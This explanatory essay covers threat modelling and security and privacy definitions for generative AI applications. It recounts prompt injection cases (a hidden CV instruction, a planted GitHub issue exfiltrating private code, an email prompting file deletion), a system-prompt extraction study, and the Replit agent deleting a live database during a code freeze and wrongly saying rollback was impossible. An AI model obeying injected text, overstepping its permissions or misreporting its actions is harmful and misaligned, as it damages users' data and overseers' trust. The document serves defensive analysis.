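# Defining security and privacy in threat models for generative AI applications

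## What a threat model is and what it needs defined

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who or what could cause harm, how, and what the people responsible do about it. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, credits Microsoft employees with important work on it from about 1999 to 2012. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analyzing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. Because the analysis uses representations, a team can work from a drawing or a description before any code exists, when changes are still easy to make.

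A generative AI application is software built around a generative model, which produces text, images or other content from the input it receives. The most common kind is a large language model, or LLM. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to such systems, also counts the user interface, the databases, the programming interfaces and the modules that process input and output as parts of the application, because ordinary components can fail too. For example, ChatGPT once leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details because of a problem in open-source software it depended on.

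### One request, step by step

A clinic might give its patients a chat assistant. A patient signs in and types, "Move my Thursday appointment to next week, and remind me what the cardiologist said about my tablets." The application gathers text from several places, sends it to a model and acts on the model's output.

1. The system prompt comes first. It holds the operator's standing instructions: the assistant's role, its rules, the tools available. The clinic's developers wrote it and do not mean the patient to see it. Terminology varies between companies. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the clinic's instructions travel in a "developer" message, and OpenAI may add a "system" message of its own that the clinic never sees.
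2. The patient wrote the user's message. The clinic's application receives it, and so does the company that runs the model, if that is someone else. Staff with access to the logs can read it later.
3. Next come retrieved documents. The application searches the patient's record and pastes relevant passages into the prompt. The cardiologist, at a different hospital, wrote one of them. The patient may see only the answer and never the passages. What the search can find depends on whose permissions it uses: an account that can open every record can bring back the wrong one.
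4. Memory consists of notes kept from earlier conversations, such as "prefers mornings". The model often generates these notes itself, out of things the patient typed and documents the application retrieved, so their authorship is mixed. Later sessions on the same account can load them.
5. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates a continuation. Some models generate hidden reasoning first, which OpenAI withholds from users and developers except, at times, in summary.
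6. A tool call follows. A tool is a program that the model can invoke, in this case the clinic's calendar. The model generates a message addressed to the tool, the application runs the tool with the clinic's credentials, and the result goes back into the conversation as a new message. Then the model runs again, and the loop continues until it ends its turn. The result contains whatever anyone has typed into the calendar.
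7. Finally there is the output. The model generated it and the patient reads it, and a copy probably stays in the logs.

This list gives only the intended readers. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested the first item. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, with an instruction never to reveal it, and a researcher steered an AI agent that tried to extract it. The agent got the code from 296 of them. A single success counted as a leak, so those models may not leak on every attempt, and a meaningless code is a milder test than a real password. Even so, any list of a system prompt's readers should include the user.

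The parts also differ in authority. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. So the assistant should treat the cardiologist's letter as information about tablets and never as an order, even if a sentence in it is phrased as one.

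### The four questions and the diagram

Threat modellers commonly organise their work around four questions, which Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014 and which run roughly as follows:

- What are we working on?
- What can go wrong?
- How will we respond?
- Have we done this well?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?" Shostack objects to this because it leads a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change. The clinic's team may be working only on the new tool that moves appointments. *Threat modeling for generative AI applications*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends starting with how much autonomy the model will have, then deciding where the application checks identity and permission.

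For the second question, the team collects possible failures, sometimes using a published list such as STRIDE, Microsoft's mnemonic for six kinds of threat. For the third, the team can decide to reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. Shostack's example of removal is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. If nobody uses the pictures again, the cheapest protection is to stop collecting them. The fourth question covers both the result and the process. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* uses the listed threats as the scope for penetration testing, in which hired testers attack the system to see whether the countermeasures work.

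To answer the first question, teams often draw a data flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, describe its four kinds of element, which fit the clinic as follows:

- External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, such as the patient and the cardiologist's hospital. A model that another company hosts belongs here too, at least under the definition in Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*.
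- Processes are running programs that take in data and do something with it: the server that assembles the prompt, the calendar tool.
- Data stores hold data. The clinic has patient records, saved memories and conversation logs.
- Data flows are the arrows between the other three.

The diagrams date from the 1970s. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, security people later added a fifth symbol, a dotted line that marks a trust boundary. A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

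Hernan and colleagues suggest checking that every data store in a finished drawing has someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. In their example, a sales system, the first draft showed figures going into a database but nobody reading them, because the customer had not thought to mention the readers. It would be easy to draw the clinic's conversation log without its readers too. The log may hold everything from all seven steps, and its readers could include support staff and outside contractors.

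Where to draw trust boundaries is partly a matter of judgement. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, has eight zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure. Hernan and colleagues would still give internal flows some attention, though less, because the team may have drawn a boundary in the wrong place. Their caution seems right for generative AI. The cardiologist's letter crosses the boundary once, when the clinic scans it, and then stays unchanged in a trusted store. If an outsider hid an instruction in the letter, the instruction is still there every time the application retrieves it.

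### Security properties and basic terms

Security specialists usually divide security into three properties. One is confidentiality, which means that only authorised principals can learn an asset's content. An asset is something the threat model protects, and a principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority something reads data or takes an action. In one of AWS's sample threats, confidentiality fails when a person with access to a public chat application enters a prompt that overrides the system prompt and gets back other patients' health data.

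Integrity means that only those authorized to change data or cause actions do so. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If this works, the candidate has made a decision they had no authority to make, even though no secret has leaked and the system is still running.

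Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. It fails if someone floods the clinic's assistant with long requests until the assistant's quota runs out and patients get error messages.

The three overlap more than their definitions suggest. AWS classifies the deletion of other patients' records under availability, while the US statute quoted in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* puts improper destruction of information under integrity. Both make sense, because the records are altered without authority and are also missing when a doctor needs them. Hernan and colleagues met a similar case and told readers not to get too hung up on the terminology. That advice is good for a team that already agrees the deletion must not happen, but less useful to a customer who has a written promise of "integrity" and wants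 to know whether it covers deletion.

Privacy is a separate idea with several meanings. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) warns against using the word as a synonym for confidentiality.

Assets include powers as well as data. The clinic has to protect patient records, perhaps the system prompt, and the ability to move an appointment. Shirey defines a principal more narrowly than the definition above, as an identity that a user claims when accessing a system, roughly a login account. AI applications need the wider definition because an assistant signed in under one account may be following instructions from the patient, the clinic or a stranger who wrote a document.

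A threat is a potential for harm, which Shirey says can come from accidents as well as attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a stated security property. Usage varies a good deal. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions, including "the inability to withstand adversity". Several others refer to a violation of the system's security policy, as does *Vulnerability* from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

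### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The attacker may type the text into the chat (direct injection) or place it in content that the application processes, such as a job candidate's CV (indirect injection). Builders can lower the risk but not eliminate it, because current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its rules forbid.

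Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection. Two incidents that Serpa and colleagues collect show why it helps to distinguish them. In 2024, members of a Telegram group got around the filters of Microsoft's image generator to make fake nudes of Taylor Swift. This was a jailbreak, because the users asked for the forbidden content themselves, and the harm lay in the images they got. In 2025, a developer asked an AI assistant to look through open issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private repository. The harm in this prompt injection came from a stranger's text directing how the assistant used the developer's access, rather than from offensive content.

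Serpa and colleagues also give a more formal test, under which an injection succeeds when the model completes the attacker's task in place of its original one. By that test, a user who gets a cheesecake recipe out of a book-summarising bot has carried out a prompt injection. The operator may be annoyed, but the test alone does not show whether anything that needed protecting was lost.

### What the second question depends on

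The answer to "What can go wrong?" depends on the assets, principals and properties that the threat model defines. Suppose a patient persuades a clinic's assistant to print its system prompt. This is a breach if the clinic listed the prompt as a confidential asset, but not if it wrote the prompt assuming that patients would read it. If the assistant shows a woman her father's test results, whether something has gone wrong depends on whether she is a principal with authority to read his record, which can't be determined from the output alone. If the assistant moves an appointment to the wrong day, it breaks a promise about correct bookings but not a promise of confidentiality.

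Hernan and colleagues suggest that the lack of criteria for success may be the biggest single problem in designing secure software. Developers think of security as code quality, network administrators think of it as firewalls, and each group can believe it has done the job. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability also depends on such criteria, because a weakness can allow a violation of policy only if there is a policy.

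Leaving the question loose works well for collecting worries. Shostack likes the plain wording because it lets more people take part and avoids arguments about what counts as a "threat". CERT/CC also allows for implicit policies, and a team hardly needs a written definition to see that patients should not read each other's records. But a loose question stops working when two people disagree about an item on the list, because each is relying on a different unwritten policy.

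AWS's format for writing down threats forces some of the missing detail into the open. Each entry has to name a source of the threat, what that source needs beforehand, the action, its impact and the assets affected. "The assistant must be secure" supplies none of these. Compare:

> In a session where patient A has signed in, the assistant must not put any part of another patient's record into a reply, a tool call or a saved memory unless the clinic has recorded A as entitled to read that record. This rule applies whatever instructions the prompt contains.

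The asset is patient B's record, the principals are patient A, patient B and the clinic, and the property is confidentiality. A tester can put an invented diagnosis into B's record, sign in as A and spend a day trying to extract it. If the diagnosis appears, the system has clearly failed to keep B's record confidential.

The sentence is also narrow enough that its gaps are easy to see. It does not cover the case where an instruction planted in the cardiologist's letter makes the assistant email A's own record to a stranger. The clinic needs a second sentence for that, and more for altered appointments and outages.

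## Why "secure and private" is ambiguous, and how to take the claim apart

A company selling a chat assistant is unlikely to offer the clinic a statement as narrow as the one about patient A and patient B. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises business customers that their data "always remains confidential, secure, and entirely owned by you". OpenAI makes more specific promises further down the page, and some of them are valuable. But the opening line doesn't specify who the data is confidential from. It can't be everyone, because the clinic's staff have to read some of it.

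### Where the loose usage comes from

Several professions work on generative AI products, and they use "secure" and "private" differently. Security engineers usually mean confidentiality, integrity and availability. Machine learning researchers who study privacy have often meant memorization, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that this view is too narrow. Safety teams worry about harmful output, so to them a secure model may be one that resists jailbreaks. Privacy lawyers want to know which company handles information about people, for what purpose and under which contract. Sales staff need something that a customer's purchasing department will accept, often a certificate.

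Suppose the clinic's manager asks all five whether the new assistant is secure and private. They can respond differently without any of them being wrong. The researcher says yes because nobody will train a model on the conversations, but the security engineer says no because every receptionist can open the logs. The safety team reports that the assistant refuses to recommend dangerous doses, the lawyer asks to see the contract with the model's provider, and the salesperson sends a certificate.

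In 2023 the security researcher Joseph Thacker complained in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* that "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" meant different things to different people. He said that job applicants could not tell what a role involved and that many arguments stemmed from unclear definitions. He proposed keeping "AI security" as the name for the whole field and adding narrower terms: application security for flaws in the software around a model, model security for theft and poisoned training data, and project security for flaws in open-source AI frameworks. He also treated safety, meaning that a model does not say harmful things, as a branch of security.

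Usage has not settled since then. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes technical and policy communities using the two terms interchangeably or inconsistently. It proposes reserving "security" for deliberate attacks and "safety" for unintended failures, but it also cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats malicious use as a safety issue. That is nearly the reverse of Thacker's arrangement. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the acronym. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the renaming to show that the English words are not synonyms, then turns to Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, covers both. An engineer who reads a requirement for *anquan* therefore has to guess whether it means safety or security.

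*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (Axios, also February 2025) reports that experts disagreed about what "safety" meant but agreed that AI security meant protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning. The meaning of "AI security" now seems to be in dispute too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, lists two current meanings: protecting AI systems from cyber threats, and the implications of advanced AI for national security. The agenda ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its priorities for cost-effectiveness. A clinic buying an assistant this year can't wait for that taxonomy, so it has to look at what the seller promises.

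### Training, encryption and separate tenants

Enterprise sales pages tend to offer the same assurances: no training on customer data, encryption, separation between customers, limited or zero retention, regional storage and certification. Each rules out a real risk.

A promise not to train on customer data closes one way a patient's words could reach a stranger, in which the conversation enters a model's training data and the model later repeats it. Providers word this promise differently. By default, OpenAI does not use business data "for training or improving our models", but a customer can opt in from a dashboard, so the clinic should find out who holds the login. Anthropic, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. For Foundry, its service for running AI models, Microsoft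 promises that without permission it will not use customers' prompts to train generative foundation models or to improve its own or anyone else's products. The promise about products is broader, but Microsoft's short support article on Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant, mentions only foundation models. Nothing suggests that Microsoft trains, say, a search ranker on those chats, but the article's wording alone would not rule it out.

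None of these promises stops a provider from storing a conversation or letting an employee read it.

Encryption protects stored data against someone who steals a disk, and data in transit against someone who taps the line. OpenAI says it uses AES-256 for storage and TLS 1.2 or higher for transit, and both are strong. However, a provider has to make data readable to process it, as TechRadar pointed out in a report on Microsoft's handling of European traffic. Anyone with access to the text at that point can read it. OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers hold their own keys, which gives customers control over the stored copy, but the data still has to be readable during processing. Encryption also doesn't help when the application itself makes an error. If the assistant retrieves the wrong patient's record, the software will decrypt the record, put it in a reply and send the reply over an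 encrypted connection to someone who shouldn't see it.

Separation between customers of a shared service is usually called tenant isolation, where a tenant is one customer's share of the service. Microsoft promises that prompts in Foundry are not available to other customers, nor to OpenAI or the other companies whose models it hosts. This should keep another hospital from seeing the clinic's data. But all the clinic's patients are in the same tenant, so the promise doesn't cover the leak they probably fear most, which is another patient reading their record.

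Colleagues are inside the tenant too. Microsoft logs prompts and responses in Copilot Chat, and the employer's IT administrator can search them. An employee who hears that the tool is private may not expect this.

Data can also leave through a feature such as web search. When Copilot Chat searches the web, it sends a few words based on the prompt to Bing, which operates separately from Microsoft 365 and handles data differently. Microsoft does not link those queries to the user's account or organisation. In Foundry, under Microsoft's product terms, the Data Protection Addendum, which governs how the company handles customers' data, does not apply when an application uses Bing to supply a model with search results, and customer data then flows outside the customer's compliance and geographic boundary. In one summary for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft writes, "Your organizational data stays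 protected within your Microsoft 365 environment." The two statements cover different products, so they do not contradict each other, but a buyer who had read only the summary would have no reason to ask about search.

### How long "zero" lasts

Even a promise of zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Under ZDR, the provider does not store prompts or outputs after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to customers they approve. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception in a footnote for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and legally required reporting. Anthropic's *API and data retention* includes a wider exception in its definition of ZDR, "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Readers can predict fairly well which images OpenAI's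 footnote covers, but it is harder to predict what a provider will consider necessary to combat misuse.

The ordinary data retention periods come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Microsoft's Foundry documentation.

| Provider | Ordinary practice | What can last longer | The strictest option |
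|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days | Data that the law requires it to keep; on consumer plans, also data it needs for security reasons | ZDR, apart from the flagged images |
| Anthropic | Deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days; keeps saved chats in other commercial products until the customer deletes them, then removes them within 30 days | Content flagged as a violation, up to 2 years; safety scores for that content, up to 7 years; user feedback, 5 years | ZDR, apart from legal duties, misuse and the results of its safety classifiers |
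| Microsoft Foundry | Stores uploaded files and message histories for some features, which the customer can delete at any time | Prompts and outputs that its abuse monitoring selects for human review | Approved customers can switch off that storage and human review, though automated review may continue |

A customer can also lose zero retention by choosing a newer model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for organisations that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times to find a version that gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved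 reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

As of November 2026, the rule also applies to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can get ZDR on the Fable models for their internal business applications for a limited time, but Anthropic may withdraw it. An older ZDR agreement therefore still covers the older models as promised.

In the dispute over this policy, "security" meant different things to the two sides. Anthropic, which wrote of "the dilemma of frontier security", wanted to keep the text to catch attackers, including people using stolen customer credentials. Many of its customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted Anthropic not to hold the text, also for security reasons. Both concerns are reasonable, and a contract clause requiring "appropriate security" would not settle which should take priority.

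The two companies have since proposed similar compromises. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, let customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and review the alerts themselves. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, would give OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. These designs could remove much of the conflict, depending on what is switched on. Anthropic makes customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review three separate options, so a clinic that chooses only the storage has not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

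### Region and certification

Regional storage limits where a provider saves data, but often not where it processes that data. OpenAI lets eligible customers store content in ten places, including Japan, India and the UAE, but lists only the United States and Europe for running the model within a region. A clinic in Osaka could keep its records in Japan and still have a model process them outside Japan.

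Microsoft also distinguishes where it processes prompts from where it stores data. In a "Global" Foundry deployment, it may process prompts in any geography where it runs the model, but stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. Under Copilot's flex routing, Microsoft may run the model in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand in Europe peaks. Stored data remains inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, except for limited pseudonymised data. Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026, but an administrator can turn it off.

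The defaults can be hard to follow even for a careful administrator. According to Microsoft's general guidance, Anthropic models in its products are off by default in the EU and the UK because the EU Data Boundary doesn't cover them. But a separate setting for those models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow, is on by default for EU and UK customers who joined after the same date in March. Someone who had read only the general guidance could easily assume that no document was leaving the boundary.

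Certification shows that an outside auditor examined certain controls within a certain scope. That is better evidence than a company's own description, and it makes it more likely that the provider has a working process for, say, removing the accounts of departed staff. Buyers should still check the scope, which may not include privacy. In January 2026, OpenAI described its SOC 2 audit, a common American review of service companies, as confirming that its controls meet industry standards for "security and confidentiality". SOC 2 also has optional criteria for privacy, availability and the accuracy of processing. OpenAI separately lists ISO/IEC 27701, a standard for managing personal information, so a buyer who cares about privacy should ask for that certificate.

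OpenAI's auditors have not examined the clinic's search tool or the permissions on its patient records. OpenAI says its practices "support your compliance" with data protection law, so the customer remains responsible for complying. Protection can also depend on which features the clinic uses. US health providers usually need a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier may handle patient data. Anthropic offers one but warns that it would not apply to web search. If the clinic's developers turn on search to improve answers about tablets, they may take those conversations outside the agreement without changing any setting labelled "privacy".

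### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a court case tested one of these assurances. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January the magistrate judge declined to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In its answers, OpenAI did not say whether it had done so or would. On 13 May the judge ordered the company to keep all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

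OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days. As OpenAI stated the policy in June 2025, this applies "unless we are required to retain it for legal or security reasons". The order therefore fell under an exception to that promise, which most users had probably never thought about.

According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR. Team was covered even though it was a business plan. ZDR customers were exempt because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them, and a different ruling could have included them.

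OpenAI objected that the demand was overbroad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. District judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025.

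OpenAI agreed that, after the duty ended, it would keep the chats it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of which look like news sites, regardless of where the users were. In October OpenAI described the remaining data as limited, dating from April to September 2025, and accessible only to a small legal and security team. The data probably goes back to April, before the order, because chats that users deleted in the second half of that month were still within their 30-day retention period in mid-May.

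OpenAI added that it would not turn this data over to anyone "at this time". The qualification was sensible, because courts can order a company to hand logs over as well as keep them. In January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These orders were separate from the one about deleted chats. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

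Suppose the clinic had built its assistant on OpenAI's ordinary API in early 2025 and told patients that every conversation is deleted after 30 days. From 13 May that statement would have been false, even though the clinic had not changed its code. A retention period describes only the provider's normal practice. If a conversation would do serious harm in a courtroom or a breach, it is safer for the provider never to store it, and safer still for the clinic not to send it.

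### Seven questions for any such claim

A seller tells the clinic, "Your patients' conversations are secure and private." The clinic can use the questions below to turn this into a claim it can check. Starting with the data helps because the other answers often differ by type of data.

1. **Which data?** Prompts and replies are the obvious part. The clinic should also ask about retrieved records, saved memories, tool results, uploaded files, web searches and feedback, and about anything the provider derives from them. Anthropic's ZDR agreements cover inputs and outputs, for instance, but the company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

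2. **Where does it sit, and with which company?** Storage and processing need separate answers. The brand of the model doesn't settle the matter either. If the clinic uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the clinic's behalf. If it uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, the data processor is Anthropic.

3. **For how long?** The clinic needs a period and also the event that starts the clock. For Anthropic's API the clock starts when the company receives or generates the text. For saved chats it starts when somebody deletes the chat, so one that nobody deletes has no end date.

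4. **Who can read it?** "Only authorised people" is not an answer. A useful list would go through other patients, reception staff, the clinic's IT administrators, the provider's reviewers and any subcontractors, and say what each can open. If the seller replies that no employee has access by default, the clinic should ask what changes the default.

5. **What may they use it for?** Training is one use among several. Others include abuse monitoring, product improvement and research. Anthropic, for example, may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits it, and may then keep it for longer.

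6. **What are the exceptions?** Common ones are legal orders, suspected misuse, preview features, and particular models or tools that the main promise leaves out. They are often in a footnote or on another page. The clinic should also ask whether the provider can change the terms, and how much warning it would give.

7. **What is the evidence?** A signed contract is worth more than a sales page, since the clinic can enforce it. Sometimes there is also a setting to inspect. When Microsoft has switched off storage for abuse monitoring, the customer's subscription record shows an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If storage is on, the entry does not appear at all, so an administrator who finds nothing should not take that as good news. A setting is still only evidence of configuration. For what the provider's staff do, the clinic needs audit reports or access logs, and for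 its own application it needs tests, such as the invented diagnosis in patient B's record.

The seller may not know some of the answers, particularly if it rents the model from another company. That doesn't necessarily rule out the product, but the clinic should write "unknown" in the threat model and plan for the worse possibility until someone finds out.

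## Deciding which failures count as security failures

Once the clinic knows what its suppliers promise, it has to decide which failures to call security failures. The label usually determines who investigates a failure, how the team tests whether it could happen again, and whether a contractual promise of "security" covers it.

There are three common ways to decide. An intent rule asks whether somebody meant to cause the failure. A property rule asks whether the failure broke confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the cause. A harm rule asks how much damage it did. The rules disagree about these four failures:

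- The assistant tells a patient to take a tablet twice a day when the cardiologist's letter says once. Nobody interfered. The model simply generated a false statement, which people in the field call a hallucination.
- An AI agent, meaning a model that can take a series of actions through tools, deletes the clinic's live database although nobody asked it to.
- The agent deletes the same database because a hostile email told it to.
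- A user gets the assistant to explain how to make a poison.

### The Replit deletion

An unprompted deletion of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, whose AI agent builds applications from plain-English requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when Lemkin had ordered no changes. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

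Much of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) attributed it to him. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which served the live application, and called the deletion unacceptable.

Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had generated a message saying that a rollback would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless describes the loss as permanent.

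The important detail for a threat model is what the agent could access. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions because development work and the live application shared one database. Lemkin's team had not realised this. TechTarget reports that Masad promised on 20 July to separate development from the live application automatically.

An email can cause much the same damage. The Hacker News (2025) describes a demonstration in which a message phrased as routine housekeeping led a browser agent to delete a user's Google Drive files without asking for confirmation.

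### Sorting failures by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* would put the two deletions in different categories. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security failure under this definition therefore requires both an attacker and the loss of a protected property, and the Replit deletion involved such a loss but no attacker.

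The paper explains the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows something changed on the way. A checksum doesn't work against Eve, who deliberately alters the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

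The paper concludes that accidents and attacks need different tools. The checksum does protect only against accidents, but the authentication code that protects against Eve also catches noise, because a message damaged by noise won't match its code.

A second analogy compares safety to the soundness of a building and security to its locks and guards. A building needs both, since a bank vault is useless on a bad foundation and a sturdy house without locks is easy to burgle. The analogy fits AI agents less well because a building's foundations and locks are separate, whereas a single permission setting in the clinic may have to provide both safety and security.

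*AI Safety vs. AI Security* treats safety and security as connected. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, which turns a security failure into a safety failure. A safety flaw can also weaken security. For example, a model that accepts its input too readily, which the paper classes as a safety flaw, is easier to attack by prompt injection. Fixing one harmful behaviour can also open a new way around the defences against injection. Some measures help one goal at the expense of the other. Making a model easier to inspect helps its developers find faults but may help attackers find them too.

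*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026, working draft) makes a similar distinction in simpler terms. In a safety issue, nobody is malicious and everyone is using the system more or less as intended, while a security issue involves at least one malicious party. Rescorla also asks policy makers to distinguish between malicious users, malicious model providers and malicious outside data. This helps because the remedies differ. A provider's filters have some effect on a malicious user of a hosted model, but none on someone who downloads an open model and removes its restrictions. For that person, Rescorla recommends limiting the damage at a later stage, such as by controlling the materials for chemical weapons.

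Rescorla calls this line conventional and somewhat blurry because both kinds of failure come from the same unpredictability in models. On this account, the wrong dose and the unprompted deletion are also much the same failure, except that the application shows the model's faulty text to a patient in the first case and passes it to a program that can delete things in the second.

### Sorting by property or by harm

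*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety, which traditionally means preventing a system from harming the world around it, from security, which means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. Qi and colleagues argue that breaking a model's guardrail is a security failure even if the advice extracted is useless, because the guardrail is a property of the system. They were responding to critics who said the bomb-making advice people had extracted from jailbroken models was too naive to be dangerous.

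The critics' point has also weakened with time. Rescorla cites evidence that models can outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique.

Qi and colleagues care less about whose definitions an organisation adopts than about whether it explicitly covers both accidents and attacks. Their best evidence that even diligent safety work can leave out attackers comes from medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. They also searched a 2023 technical report on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, though a word count is crude evidence.

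The table applies each rule to the four failures.

| Failure | Intent rule | Property rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, no attacker | Not security | Not security: no record leaked or changed | Security, if the patient could be badly hurt |
| Unprompted deletion | Not security | Security: integrity and availability | Security, though less clearly once the data is back |
| Deletion caused by a hostile email | Security | Security: integrity and availability | Same as for the unprompted deletion |
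| Instructions for a poison | Depends on what the user meant to do | Security only if the operator promised that the guardrail would hold | Depends on whether the instructions work and anyone uses them |

The harm rule is the least useful of the three for assigning work. It assigns the wrong dose to security engineers, who probably can't fix it, and it misses attacks that fail. In the same month as the Replit deletion, an attacker planted code in an extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* describes the code as data-wiping and reports nearly one million installs of the extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code went out in an official release but did not run because of a syntax error. The attack therefore did customers roughly no harm, but a security team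 should still deal with it.

The intent rule is hard to apply to the poison example. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists avoiding harmful instructions under safety and defending against jailbreaks under security. If the model answers a plain request, that looks like a safety failure, but it becomes a security failure if the same user needs a jailbreak to get the same text for the same purpose. Rescorla's version is more consistent, because a malicious user makes it a security issue with or without a jailbreak, but it puts a chemistry student and a poisoner who type the same words in different categories.

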